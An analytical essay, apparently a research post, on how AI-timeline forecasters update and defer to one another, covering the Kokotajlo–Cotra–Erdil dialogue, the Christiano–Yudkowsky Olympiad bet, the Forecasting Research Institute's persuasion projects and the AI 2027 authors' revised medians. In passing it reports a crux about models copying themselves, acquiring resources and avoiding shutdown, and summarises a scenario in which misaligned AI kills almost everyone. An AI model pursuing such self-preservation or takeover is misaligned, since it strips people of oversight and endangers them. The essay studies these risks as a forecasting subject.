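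His other estimates show how much this mattered. He put present uplift at 2, and thought that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of about 20. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings:

4.25 × 3.5 months ≈ 15 months, and 4.25 × 5 months ≈ 21 months.

In this simple version of the forecast, deference delayed the Automated Coder by about six months, from late 2027 to the spring of 2028.

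The survey figures were weak enough to justify some caution. The earlier one was a median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool, and the later one was a geometric mean, so they weren't quite comparable. Lifland and Greenblatt may have noticed something like this, but readers can't tell from the phrase "subjective sense". Greenblatt had also privately given Kokotajlo an estimate that AI was speeding up AI research as a whole by a factor of 1.7, which Kokotajlo used when he settled on 2 for coding. If Greenblatt generally underrates AI's usefulness, both numbers he influenced will make the forecast too late.

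### Counting one fact three times

The usual danger in deferring to other people is that several of their opinions may rest on the same evidence. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2035 a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4. She then sees an unpublished result that is three times as likely if AGI will arrive by 2035 as if it won't. Her odds rise to 3 to 4, or about 43%.

Now suppose that she hasn't seen the result, but three of her colleagues have. Over the next month each of them mentions, without explaining why, that they now expect AGI sooner. If she treats each remark as new evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3, she gets

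(1/4) × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27/4,

or 87%. The right answer is still 43%, because there is still only one result. Her colleagues have told her nothing false, and she would have been right to update on any one of their remarks if she had heard only that one.

Forecasters can also go wrong by ignoring colleagues. Suppose two forecasters both began at 20%, and each moved to 43% because of one fact with a likelihood ratio of 3. If they relied on different facts, both should combine the two, which gives odds of 9 to 4, or 69%. If they relied on the same fact, both should stay at 43%. Their forecasts are identical in either case, so they can find out which applies only by asking each other what they have seen. They may not think to ask, because they already seem to agree.

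Most real cases fall somewhere between these. A colleague who has seen the same benchmark score may understand it better, so if he takes it seriously, that is a reason to raise one's own likelihood ratio for it, perhaps from 3 to 4, but not to multiply the odds by 3 again.

### Three forecasters compare their reasons

Ideally, forecasters would ask other people what they have seen, and a November 2023 dialogue came close to this. Habryka had Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil write to one another for about three hours to find out why their medians for AI that could do 99% of remote jobs were 4, 13 and 40 years away.

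Kokotajlo and Cotra differed partly over what they called the compute overhang, meaning that in 2023 AI companies could still train much larger models by spending more on chips already for sale. Cotra expected a single training run to cost tens of billions of dollars within three or four years. After that, growth would require new data centres and chip factories, and progress would slow. She gave a 25% chance that AI would be able to do the remote jobs before this slowdown, and Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not. Small disagreements about how much computation AGI needs therefore produced large differences in their medians. A forecaster who thinks the growth possible before the slowdown will fall just short of what AGI needs may have to add a decade to a date that would otherwise be within a few years.

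Erdil and Cotra also thought Kokotajlo's forecast made little allowance for Hofstadter's law, the programmers' joke that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you take Hofstadter's law into account. Kokotajlo answered that people underestimate delays when they imagine a series of steps, but not when they extend a measured trend, and that nobody halves the slope of falling solar prices to be safe. He said he could easily picture AGI in 2025, two years away, and had doubled the wait to get 2027. He was willing to add a few more years, but not fifteen.

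Erdil thought the main obstacle was transfer, the ability to apply learning to unfamiliar tasks. Human brains evolved for life on the savannah but can also run companies, whereas language models seemed much worse at learning things unlike their training data. Cotra agreed that the models were worse at this, but thought AI could transform the world without it. She compared the likely systems to grizzly bears, which are born with an instinct for catching salmon. An AI with similarly strong instincts for programming might automate AI research even if it could learn little else. She expected the gaps in its abilities to cause many small delays, and Kokotajlo expected AI companies to get past them quickly.

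Erdil's median was so much later mostly because he didn't trust forecasts based on computing power. He gave a 50% chance that such models captured most of what mattered. If he were sure they did, he would more or less agree with Cotra, but if they didn't, he saw no other clear path to AGI and expected a long wait. Giving the two cases equal weight can easily produce a median of 40 years, for instance if AGI has an 85% chance of arriving within 40 years when the models are right and a 15% chance when they are wrong.

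Kokotajlo asked why the extra work would take thirty years after 2030, rather than three or three hundred. Erdil said he was only stating the odds at which he would bet, and that he saw no reason to trust his own reasoning as much as the others seemed to trust theirs. Kokotajlo thought models and debates were a better guide than suspicion of startling conclusions. Neither persuaded the other, and more argument probably wouldn't have helped, because they disagreed about how much weight to give arguments.

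Near the end, Kokotajlo wrote a scenario in which AGI arrives in 2026, and all three said how likely they would consider AGI by 2027 if they saw each stage happen.

| Stage of the scenario | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before it begins | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| Early 2024: a better model than GPT-4, which can operate a computer | 50% | 28% | 6% |
| Mid-2024: a popular general-purpose assistant that works by itself | 65% | 37% | 12% |
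| Early 2025: a model that plays some new games decently at the first try | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| Mid-2025: an assistant that keeps learning and doubles AI researchers' productivity | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| Early 2026: AI does basically all the research at its company | 95% | 87% | 95% |
| Mid-2026: superintelligent AGI | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At the stage set in early 2026, Erdil's odds rose by a factor of 44, while Kokotajlo's and Cotra's only about doubled. When the others questioned this, Erdil explained that he had pictured an AI that could run nearly the whole company. If the AI did only the research, he said, he might raise his 30% slightly or not at all. This was probably the largest change to any estimate in the conversation, and it came from clarifying what a sentence meant.

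None of the three announced a new median. Kokotajlo admitted that he had been wrong to assume companies would pursue AGI by the fastest route, but he thought the slower route added only a few years and kept his date of 2027. To explain the lack of movement, Cotra said she gave a 25% chance to Kokotajlo's scenario or something even faster, while he gave it 50%, and she described the difference as a single bit of evidence that only one of them had. In odds, the difference is a factor of 3, the same as for the one unpublished result in the example above. A difference that small can produce a nine-year gap between two medians, and people can rarely trace it to anything in particular.

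### What they thought a year later

In January 2025 the participants returned to the dialogue in its comments. Greenblatt, who hadn't taken part, reviewed Erdil's description of his median future. Erdil had imagined individual AI companies earning about $30 billion a year in ten years, and an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in five. Greenblatt pointed out that OpenAI's revenue was on course to reach that level in 2026, and that the gold medal would probably come in 2025. Erdil said the point about revenue was especially telling, and shortened his estimate for the automation of remote jobs from 40 years to 30. He didn't shorten it further because AI's ability to stay coherent over long tasks had improved only about as fast as he expected.

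Cotra now roughly shared Greenblatt's view, which he placed halfway between her old one and Kokotajlo's. Her median had been 13 years and Kokotajlo's was 4, and the geometric mean of the two puts her new median at about 7. Her main reason for the change was AI's progress on tests she had begun funding around the time of the dialogue, made of tasks that take experts between 15 minutes and a few hours. She had expected AI to master these tests in two to three years, but it was on course to do so in half that time.

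Kokotajlo's forecast had hardly changed and was still 2027. Cotra told him that their forecasts would now be the same if useful AI assistants, which could book flights and do the shopping, had also arrived when she expected. He replied that he had never predicted them so early. In a scenario he published in 2021, they don't appear until 2026, a year or two before superintelligence. Because he had written the scenario down, she could see that the lack of assistants was evidence against her view but not against his.

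So events persuaded Cotra and Erdil of things that three hours of argument had not. The dialogue still helped, because it gave Greenblatt written expectations to check. Kokotajlo has since repeated the exercise several times with other people. He reports that they valued writing out their own median scenario more than the discussion that followed, and that later sessions mostly dropped the discussion.

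### When forecasters defer to each other

Cotra wrote in the same comments that she now deferred heavily on timelines to Greenblatt and to engineers at METR and Redwood Research, because they understood the theoretical arguments as well as she did and had used the latest AI systems far more. AI agents were still useless to her in her work, and she couldn't tell whether this was a sign that the benchmark scores were misleading. Her intuition was closer to that of a sceptical commenter, but she was largely going along with her social circle, which didn't think this mattered much.

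Her choice of people is well reasoned. She had used a similar method in 2023, when she gave the most weight to Carl Shulman because he had most often been right when they disagreed, but allowed for his tendency to expect things too soon. Choosing advisers by their record and correcting for their usual bias is much better than following whoever is nearby.

But members of this small group also influence each other. By January 2025 Greenblatt had moved towards the view that Kokotajlo expressed in the dialogue, and Cotra was deferring to Greenblatt. That August Kokotajlo gave a later median after a conversation with Greenblatt, and a year later he was deferring to Greenblatt about the doubling time of uplift. The views of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Greenblatt have come closer together, but part of this is one person's judgement spreading through the group, so it shouldn't be read as three experts independently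 confirming each other.

For his August 2026 estimate, Kokotajlo published both the 3.5 months he got from the surveys and the 5 months he used after deferring to other researchers, so readers can see his estimate without the deference. If every forecaster did this, they could combine their independent estimates without counting anyone's view twice.

### The Olympiad bet

Another way to decide whom to trust is to have people bet on their disagreements. In the autumn of 2021, Yudkowsky debated the alignment researcher Paul Christiano about whether AI would transform the world gradually or in a sudden jump. In a transcript of part of the debate, Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky discuss how big a jump AlphaGo was, and Christiano asks whether Yudkowsky could say in advance what a graph of chess programs' strength over time would look like.

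Yudkowsky and Christiano struggled to find a prediction on which their theories differed and which would be settled before AGI arrived. Yudkowsky named several events that he thought were more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling within a four-year period before AI ends the world. But Christiano noted that Yudkowsky could hardly collect on that bet until just before the world ended. They finally settled on whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano put the chance of this at less than 8%, and the chance of an AI solving the contest's hardest problem at 4%. Yudkowsky put the chance of a gold medal at more than 16%.

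Christiano also wrote down how he would react if he lost. He would raise his chance of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his chance of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. Yudkowsky would get "1 bit of epistemic credit". The event was twice as likely on Yudkowsky's forecast as on Christiano's, so someone who had trusted them equally should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much. If no AI won gold, Christiano would gain much less:

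(1 − 0.08) / (1 − 0.16) = 0.92 / 0.84 ≈ 1.1.

One reader objected that doubling Yudkowsky's weight was far too much, because neither man had thought about the Olympiad for long. Christiano largely agreed, and said it would be reasonable not to update much. He had never worked on automated theorem proving, there was no trend to extrapolate, and he and Yudkowsky were hopeful about similar methods. The question therefore had little to do with their real disagreement. He was also uneasy that Yudkowsky's side of the bet was the conventional one, as a commenter had claimed that most people in deep learning would give a probability above 16%.

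In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* describes the medals as unofficial and reports that each system solved five of the six problems. Willison's *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* adds that both scored 35 points out of 42 and failed on problem 6, usually the hardest. Christiano had therefore lost on the gold medal, but neither system had achieved the result to which he gave a 4% chance.

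A prediction market on the question paid out with Christiano's agreement, but neither man seems to have published what he learned from it. By Christiano's own rule, the result should have roughly doubled his odds of transformative AI by 2040. OpenAI's method may be more informative than the medal, because a specialized theorem prover could have won gold without providing much evidence about AGI. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), OpenAI said it had used a general-purpose reasoning model without tools, not one built for the Olympiad.

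The result is also weak evidence about which man to believe on other questions. A factor of 2 is less evidence than it would take to move from Cotra's 25% to Kokotajlo's 50%. Five independent wins of the same size would multiply to a factor of 32, which is why Christiano wanted more bets, but he and Yudkowsky had struggled to agree on even one. A commenter who returned to the post after the result had lost track of what the original disagreement was.

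### Predictions from inside AI companies

People at AI companies see new models before anyone else, so their forecasts may contain private information. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) listed their views as a small reason for the group's shorter timelines. Some company researchers whom the group respects were still predicting, in public and in private, that AI would automate AI research sooner than the group expected. The group didn't give this much weight, since many other researchers expect it later. But it argued that if nobody at the companies expected an Automated Coder by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt that one was coming, so the fact that some people there do expect it must be at least a little evidence in favour.

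Conservation of expected evidence applies here too. Early predictions from a few respected researchers are weak evidence, because the companies employ thousands of people and some would probably predict an early date in any case. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of hearing such predictions is 99% if an Automated Coder is coming by 2029 and 90% if it isn't. Hearing them then multiplies the odds of an Automated Coder by 2029 by only 1.1, whereas hearing none would have divided those odds by ten.

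In her 2019 essay "The AI Timelines Scam", the researcher Jessica Taylor argued that funding rewards people who promise results soon, so they come to believe their own promises. She didn't accuse most people of lying deliberately. Her examples included the Human Brain Project, whose founder predicted in 2009 that it would simulate a human brain within ten years. It received about €1.3 billion from the European Union, and by 2013 many people considered it a failure. Taylor also described an organization that claimed AGI was probably less than twenty years away and kept many of its reasons secret because revealing them might bring AGI closer. A colleague of hers called this a really good lie, since nobody could disprove it. She also thought the field discouraged doubters by demanding that critics such as Gary Marcus offer their own solutions.

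Scott Alexander replied that one could write an equally convincing essay about biases towards long timelines, so Taylor's examples shouldn't change anyone's mind. Taylor didn't think she could write that essay honestly. Another commenter suggested it might argue that researchers who say AGI is far away, but that narrower AI will change everything, get most of the prestige and funding without having to think about the dangers. Incentives clearly exist on both sides, but neither Taylor nor her critics measured which are stronger. Six years later, another commenter wrote that their own view of AI's practical effects had been far too pessimistic, and that the people promoting AI in 2019 had been right about the direction, whatever their motives.

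Taylor's point about secrecy is harder to answer. When someone won't give their reasons, a listener can't tell private evidence from wishful thinking, or find out whether two insiders are relying on the same secret. As a partial solution, one of her readers suggested that forecasters publish their forecasts and say what share of each depends on reasons they won't disclose, so that listeners could at least discount that part.

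Bias can also distort the change between someone's reports less than it distorts each report. AI Futures Project thinks Anthropic's employees probably exaggerate how much AI speeds them up. But if they exaggerated by the same factor in both surveys, the growth between the surveys would still be accurate, because the factor cancels out. Similarly, a researcher who always says AGI is three years away tells a listener nothing, however honest he is. But if a habitual optimist suddenly moves his date in either direction, he may have seen something new.

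Cotra's doubts about company employees were more specific than Taylor's. She granted that they have the most practical experience, but found them less rigorous about the theory, and some had wrongly predicted that AGI would arrive between 2020 and 2025. She thought their incentives and social surroundings would lead to this sort of error. Another commenter questioned even their practical experience, arguing that most employees don't spend their time running AI agents and only a minority work on agents that use unreleased models.

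Anthropic's official forecast is one test of what insiders know. In March 2025 the company told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", with abilities at least equal to a Nobel Prize winner's in most fields, by late 2026 or early 2027. Greenblatt put the chance of this at about 6% in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in late 2025, and assumed that Anthropic meant roughly 50%. Moving from 6% to 50% requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 16, so Anthropic's private evidence would have to be very strong to account for the whole difference.

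Greenblatt worked out what Anthropic's forecast implied for the months before its deadline and compared this with the trend in METR's time horizon. For powerful AI to arrive in March 2027, AI would have to automate nearly all research engineering by December 2026. The trend suggested that AI would complete only half of the 16-hour tasks in METR's tests by then, and those tests are tidier than real engineering work.

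He also answered people who expected progress to outpace the trend. AI might speed up AI research, but he expected a large effect only once AI was much more capable. A breakthrough might come, but breakthroughs big enough to break the trend seemed to happen about once a decade. He had more sympathy for the observation that AI could barely do independent programming eighteen months earlier and was now fairly good at it. He proposed to call the forecast false if, at the start of July 2027, AI obviously couldn't automate AI research or most remote office work. He added that one failed 50% forecast shouldn't count too heavily against the people who made it.

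In Greenblatt's reconstruction of the forecast, AI makes Anthropic's research engineers 1.8 times as fast by March 2026, almost 3 times by June and 5 times by September. Anthropic staff reported a factor of 4 in their April survey, which would put progress ahead of the forecast. Kokotajlo, who had seen that survey and allowed for other evidence, estimated coding uplift at a factor of 2 in August, which would put progress well behind. The two measures aren't identical, but the gap is large. Outsiders deciding how far to defer to Anthropic about 2027 first have to decide which estimate of AI's help in 2026 to believe.

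## Experiments on whether discussion changes forecasts

None of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil announced a new median after three hours of argument in 2023, but three people are too few to show how often discussion changes forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has worked with larger groups. In two of its projects, people who disagreed about AI spent weeks or months trying to persuade each other. In a third, it repeatedly surveys the same panel about AI. The two debates mainly measured how likely participants thought AI was to cause a catastrophe by 2100. Much of the disagreement about that risk turned out to be about timing, so the debates are still relevant to AI timelines.

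### The persuasion tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters, who have top records in forecasting tournaments, and experts on dangers such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. The tournament had 172 questions and four stages of forecasting and discussion. One aim, according to FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, was to find out whether people with opposing views could persuade each other.

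Participants competed in teams for money, as Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains that the incentives favoured both accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. But nobody can yet check whether an argument about 2100 had that effect.

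AI experts and superforecasters did not persuade each other much about AI risk, according to *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. The median expert gave a 12% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance of human extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%. The groups often agreed about the near future, but they differed on when an AI would first win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Experts predicted 2030 and superforecasters 2035, both later than it actually happened.

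Some readers doubted that the tournament had been a fair test of persuasion. Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI before, and that they couldn't absorb them in a couple of months while also considering a dozen other questions. One participant, Peter McCluskey, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. He also admitted that he hadn't prepared an answer to the view that recent AI progress was mostly hype, because he had half forgotten that smart people held it. Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out.

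### Eight weeks with an opponent

FRI designed its next project to meet these objections. It recruited 11 sceptics from the tournament's participants, nine of them superforecasters. All 11 had put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 below 1%. It also recruited 11 people whom it expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. Most were AI safety researchers or other researchers who knew the field. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some of them.

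The two groups worked together in April and May 2023. FRI paid them by the hour, for up to ten hours a week. The sceptics read Holden Karnofsky's essays on why this could be the most important century in history, and most of them attended question sessions with experts from DeepMind and elsewhere. Everyone argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, during which they had to summarize each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

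They were forecasting an existential catastrophe, which meant either extinction or a collapse that kept humanity tiny or very poor for a million years.

| Chance of AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The median concerned participant's odds were 333 times the median sceptic's at the start and 208 times at the end, still a very large gap. Much of this small change didn't come from the debate. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three credited the way governments and the public were reacting to GPT-4, and only one cited something that sounds like an argument, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arrived. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts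 and four lowered them.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked each group for the best arguments on both sides, their answers largely matched. The concerned participants could explain that extinction would take many steps, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for danger is mostly theoretical. The sceptics could explain that nobody knows how to control a very capable AI, and that companies have reasons to be careless. The researchers acknowledge, though, that people can summarize an argument without having fully absorbed it.

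The choice of participants probably made the result look more discouraging than it should. The sceptics had already been through one persuasion tournament and still gave less than 1%. Anyone who had been persuaded to go above that level during the tournament wasn't eligible, so FRI was working with the people who had proved hardest to convince.

### How to measure a crux

FRI also asked participants to look for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds. It wanted questions that would be answered by 2030, so that people wouldn't have to wait until 2100 to learn something. Participants and staff proposed about 250. FRI turned 33 of them into forecasting questions that participants spent about ten minutes on, and asked participants to spend an hour on each of four questions.

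Each participant estimated the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, P(U), the probability of the event in the crux, P(C), and the probability of the catastrophe if that event happened, P(U | C). The researchers then used conservation of expected evidence to calculate P(U | not C).

The first measure, the value of information, is how much of a person's uncertainty about U they should expect to lose by learning whether C happened. The published figures match a standard formula, in which the uncertainty in a probability p is

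h(p) = −p log₁₀ p − (1 − p) log₁₀(1 − p).

This is zero when someone is certain and highest at 50%. The value of information is then

h(P(U)) − [P(C) × h(P(U | C)) + P(not C) × h(P(U | not C))].

The project's best crux for bringing the two groups together was about METR, then called ARC Evals. It asked whether METR or a similar organization would conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Blake, a sceptic, and Yael, from the concerned group, were the median pair on this question. (Both names are aliases.)

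| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance that evaluators find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Chance of catastrophe if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Chance of catastrophe if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

For Yael, the formula gives 0.2337 − 0.2305 = 0.0032, about 1.4% of what she would gain from knowing for certain whether the catastrophe would happen. The question was still among the most informative for the concerned group.

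The second measure, the value of discrimination, is how much closer two people should expect to be once they know the answer. Blake and Yael disagree about how likely C is, so the researchers took the geometric mean of their odds:

√(0.176 × 0.460) ≈ 0.285, which is a probability of about 22%.

The expected gap is then

0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points,

or one point less than now. Rosenberg and colleagues, who measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale, put the reduction at 5.35%, or about 1.2 points.

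If evaluators find these abilities, Yael becomes more worried and the gap between Yael and Blake grows. The gap shrinks only if evaluators find nothing, because Yael then becomes a little less worried while Blake's view stays the same.

I think the expected reduction comes almost entirely from their disagreement about C. If Yael uses her own 31.5% for the chance of C, the expected gap is still 22.7 points, because she can't expect her own forecast to fall on average. With Blake's 15%, it is 20.9 points. He expects her forecast to fall because he thinks C is less likely than she does. If they gave the same probability on a question, the expected gap would stay about the same, even if the answer would change one of their forecasts a great deal.

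These values depend on people knowing how they would react to events, and some evidence suggests they don't. Concerned participants often said that particular AI policies would hardly change their forecasts, but three of them then lowered their forecasts during the project because of the political response to AI. Participants also considered a scenario in which AI kills large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. Among concerned participants, the median estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe in that case was 37% after ten minutes' thought and 17% after an hour's.

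### What the debaters expected about dates

The two groups almost agreed on the chance that powerful AI would arrive by 2100. The median sceptic gave 90%, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. "Powerful AI" meant AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains.

They disagreed much more about what would follow. FRI asked when AI would replace humans as the main force that determines the future and have as much power over us as we had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Three of the 11 sceptics answered "never".

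The sceptics expected such a long delay for several reasons. An AI that can do 95% of cognitive work may still need people for the rest, as they thought had happened with self-driving cars. Robots may improve more slowly than software, and an AI would need physical abilities to take control of physical resources. Companies and governments may also decide not to use powerful AI widely, or find it too expensive. The median sceptic gave a 20% chance that one of these last two reasons would keep powerful AI from being widely used in 2100, compared with 4% for the concerned group.

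The groups also disagreed about economic growth. The concerned group gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and the sceptics gave 2%. Every sceptic gave a lower chance than anyone in the concerned group.

FRI then asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a large fall in wellbeing. These are the median answers, so they don't add up exactly:

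| When AI first causes one of these outcomes | Concerned participants | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

Over the whole period, the groups' forecasts are close. The sceptics mostly expect the danger to come later, so a good deal of their apparent disagreement about the danger of AI was about timelines. But I wouldn't put much weight on anyone's forecast for the year 2450, and several participants said they had little confidence in their own.

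### The LEAP panel

FRI's third project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), is a survey rather than a debate. It asks AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public for new forecasts every month. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that following the same people over time may help distinguish genuine revisions from noise. An ordinary survey can't, since its average may shift just because different people answered.

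*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that, in the panel's early results, uncertainty within each expert's forecast and disagreement between experts each accounted for about half of the total variation. So even if discussion had brought every expert to the same central estimate, roughly half of the variation would have remained.

The eighth survey, or wave, ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, and the Forecasting Research Institute published the results in June in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. A footnote instead describes the milestone as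 beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That could be harder to reach, so the panellists may not all have had the same event in mind.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist before 2100. Assuming it would, the median expert's date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

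These medians assume that AGI arrives this century, so they are earlier than the panel's overall medians would be. If we treat the experts' median answers as one person's forecast, that person gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving this century and, if it does, a 50% chance of arriving by 2050. The overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. It reaches 50% in about 2057, when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%.

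The survey also asked when most LEAP panellists would *agree* that AGI exists, which could be later than its arrival if they are slow to accept it. Questions about a panel's future opinion are easy to misread. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had already revised its first report on LEAP after critics found an error in how it handled such a question.

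The June report measures how much panellists changed their forecasts of AI's impact by 2040, not of when AGI will arrive, despite its title. Panellists had answered the impact question in the first wave, in the summer of 2025. They rated AI on a ten-point scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9.

| Average expected impact by 2040 | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
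|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The expert and superforecaster rows cover the 264 people who answered both times. About three-quarters of participants stayed within a point of their earlier answer, while 15% raised their answer by more than that and 11% lowered it by more than that. Part of the change is probably noise, since so many people moved in opposite directions and people rarely give exactly the same answer twice. But the most common choice among superforecasters also rose, from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century".

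The Forecasting Research Institute doesn't attribute this rise to any particular event, but AI was advancing quickly during its survey. When the survey opened, the best 80% time horizon on METR's tests was 1.5 hours, and experts predicted it would reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR had added a model with a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes.

### Why discussion moved people so little

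One possible explanation is that the two sides already had most of the same evidence. By 2023 the main arguments about AI risk had been public for years, and the sceptics had spent months on the subject in the tournament. If people disagree about how to interpret shared evidence, discussing it again may not bring them closer. The concerned participants weren't simply stubborn, since they changed their forecasts when politicians and the public began to take AI more seriously.

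Academics who work with their opponents also often change their beliefs only slightly, even on questions they can test. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of the scholars it covers said they or their opponent had changed their beliefs. Another 24% said nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated.

The groups also had very different priors about the distant future. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The others started from the many species that died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. Both agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. When priors are this far apart, even an argument that really changes someone's mind can leave the forecasts far apart. If a sceptic at 0.1% hears a very strong argument, with a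 likelihood ratio of 10, their forecast rises only to about 1%.

Distrust probably contributed too. For each group, the most informative question about the years before 2030 was whether people like them would change their minds. If at least three of five named AI safety researchers halved their estimates of the risk, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop from 25% to 6%. Seven of the nine sceptics who considered the same question wouldn't change their estimates at all. One of them, Gus, said these researchers seemed to think very differently from him, so if they couldn't convince him now, he wasn't sure why a change in their views should.

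Gus's position is defensible. He had already heard the researchers' reasons, and counting their opinions as well would risk using the same evidence twice. Neither side had a clearly better record, either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall on the 38 tournament questions that had answers by mid-2025.

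The last explanation is that the questions resolve too late. Events before 2030 give only limited evidence about 2100, and even resolving the METR question would remove only about 5% of the median pair's disagreement. But FRI asked about these events one at a time, so its results don't show how much several surprises together would change people's forecasts.

I think different priors and a lack of new evidence explain most of the result, and distrust made it harder for each side to learn from the other. If so, AI timelines should be easier to change than forecasts of extinction, because someone who expects AGI within ten years can be visibly wrong within two or three. LEAP offers some support for this. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the gap between experts and superforecasters on AI's impact by 2040 fell from 0.36 points to 0.17, mostly because the superforecasters raised their forecasts.

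## The AI 2027 authors' revisions, later and then earlier

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland have expected AGI within about a decade since at least mid-2024, so they can learn a good deal about whether they are right from a year or two of events. They have kept an unusually full record of their forecasts. Over 2025 each made his median forecast for AGI about three years later, and in April 2026 each made it about a year and a half earlier. By their own account, the first change came more from repairs to their model than from new evidence, and the second came mostly from new AI systems.

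### The scenario and its authors

Kokotajlo made his name as a forecaster with "What 2026 Looks Like", a 2021 story about how AI would develop over the next five years. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that someone who missed the publication date could mistake the story for a slightly garbled history of the years that followed. Kokotajlo had promised a sequel about 2027 and beyond, but OpenAI hired him about a year later, and he couldn't speculate as freely in public there. He left in mid-2024, founded the AI Futures Project and published the sequel, *AI 2027*, in April 2025. Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean worked on it with him, and Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging.

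In the story, AI gets steadily better at programming until early 2027, when it can do nearly all the coding at the leading AI company. That speeds up AI research, which produces better AI, and within about a year the company has superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. The story has two endings. In one, the company keeps racing against China, and AI systems with goals of their own kill almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and keeps control of its AI.

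In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland explained why the team chose 2027. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 when Lifland wrote the first draft in early 2024. Kokotajlo thought AI was already good at most things except long tasks with many steps, and that companies had barely started training it on those. He also thought AI would max out every benchmark he knew of by the end of 2027 if its trend continued. By publication, his median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, but moving the story a year or two later would have required a lot of rewriting, and the whole team still considered 2027 one of the most likely years, or close to it.

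### The published medians

These tables give each change in the two men's median forecasts for AGI, with the reasons the AI Futures Project recorded. The project now defines AGI as Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | first recorded figure |
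| Early 2020 | 2050 | none recorded |
| November 2020 | 2030 | none recorded |
| August 2021 | 2029 | none recorded |
| December 2022 | 2027 | none recorded, but he had joined OpenAI that year |
| February 2025 | 2028 | an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic |
| August 2025 | end of 2029 | broad agreement with Ryan Greenblatt's reasons |
| November 2025 | 2030 | progress slower than in *AI 2027* |
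| January 2026 | December 2030 | the rebuilt model |
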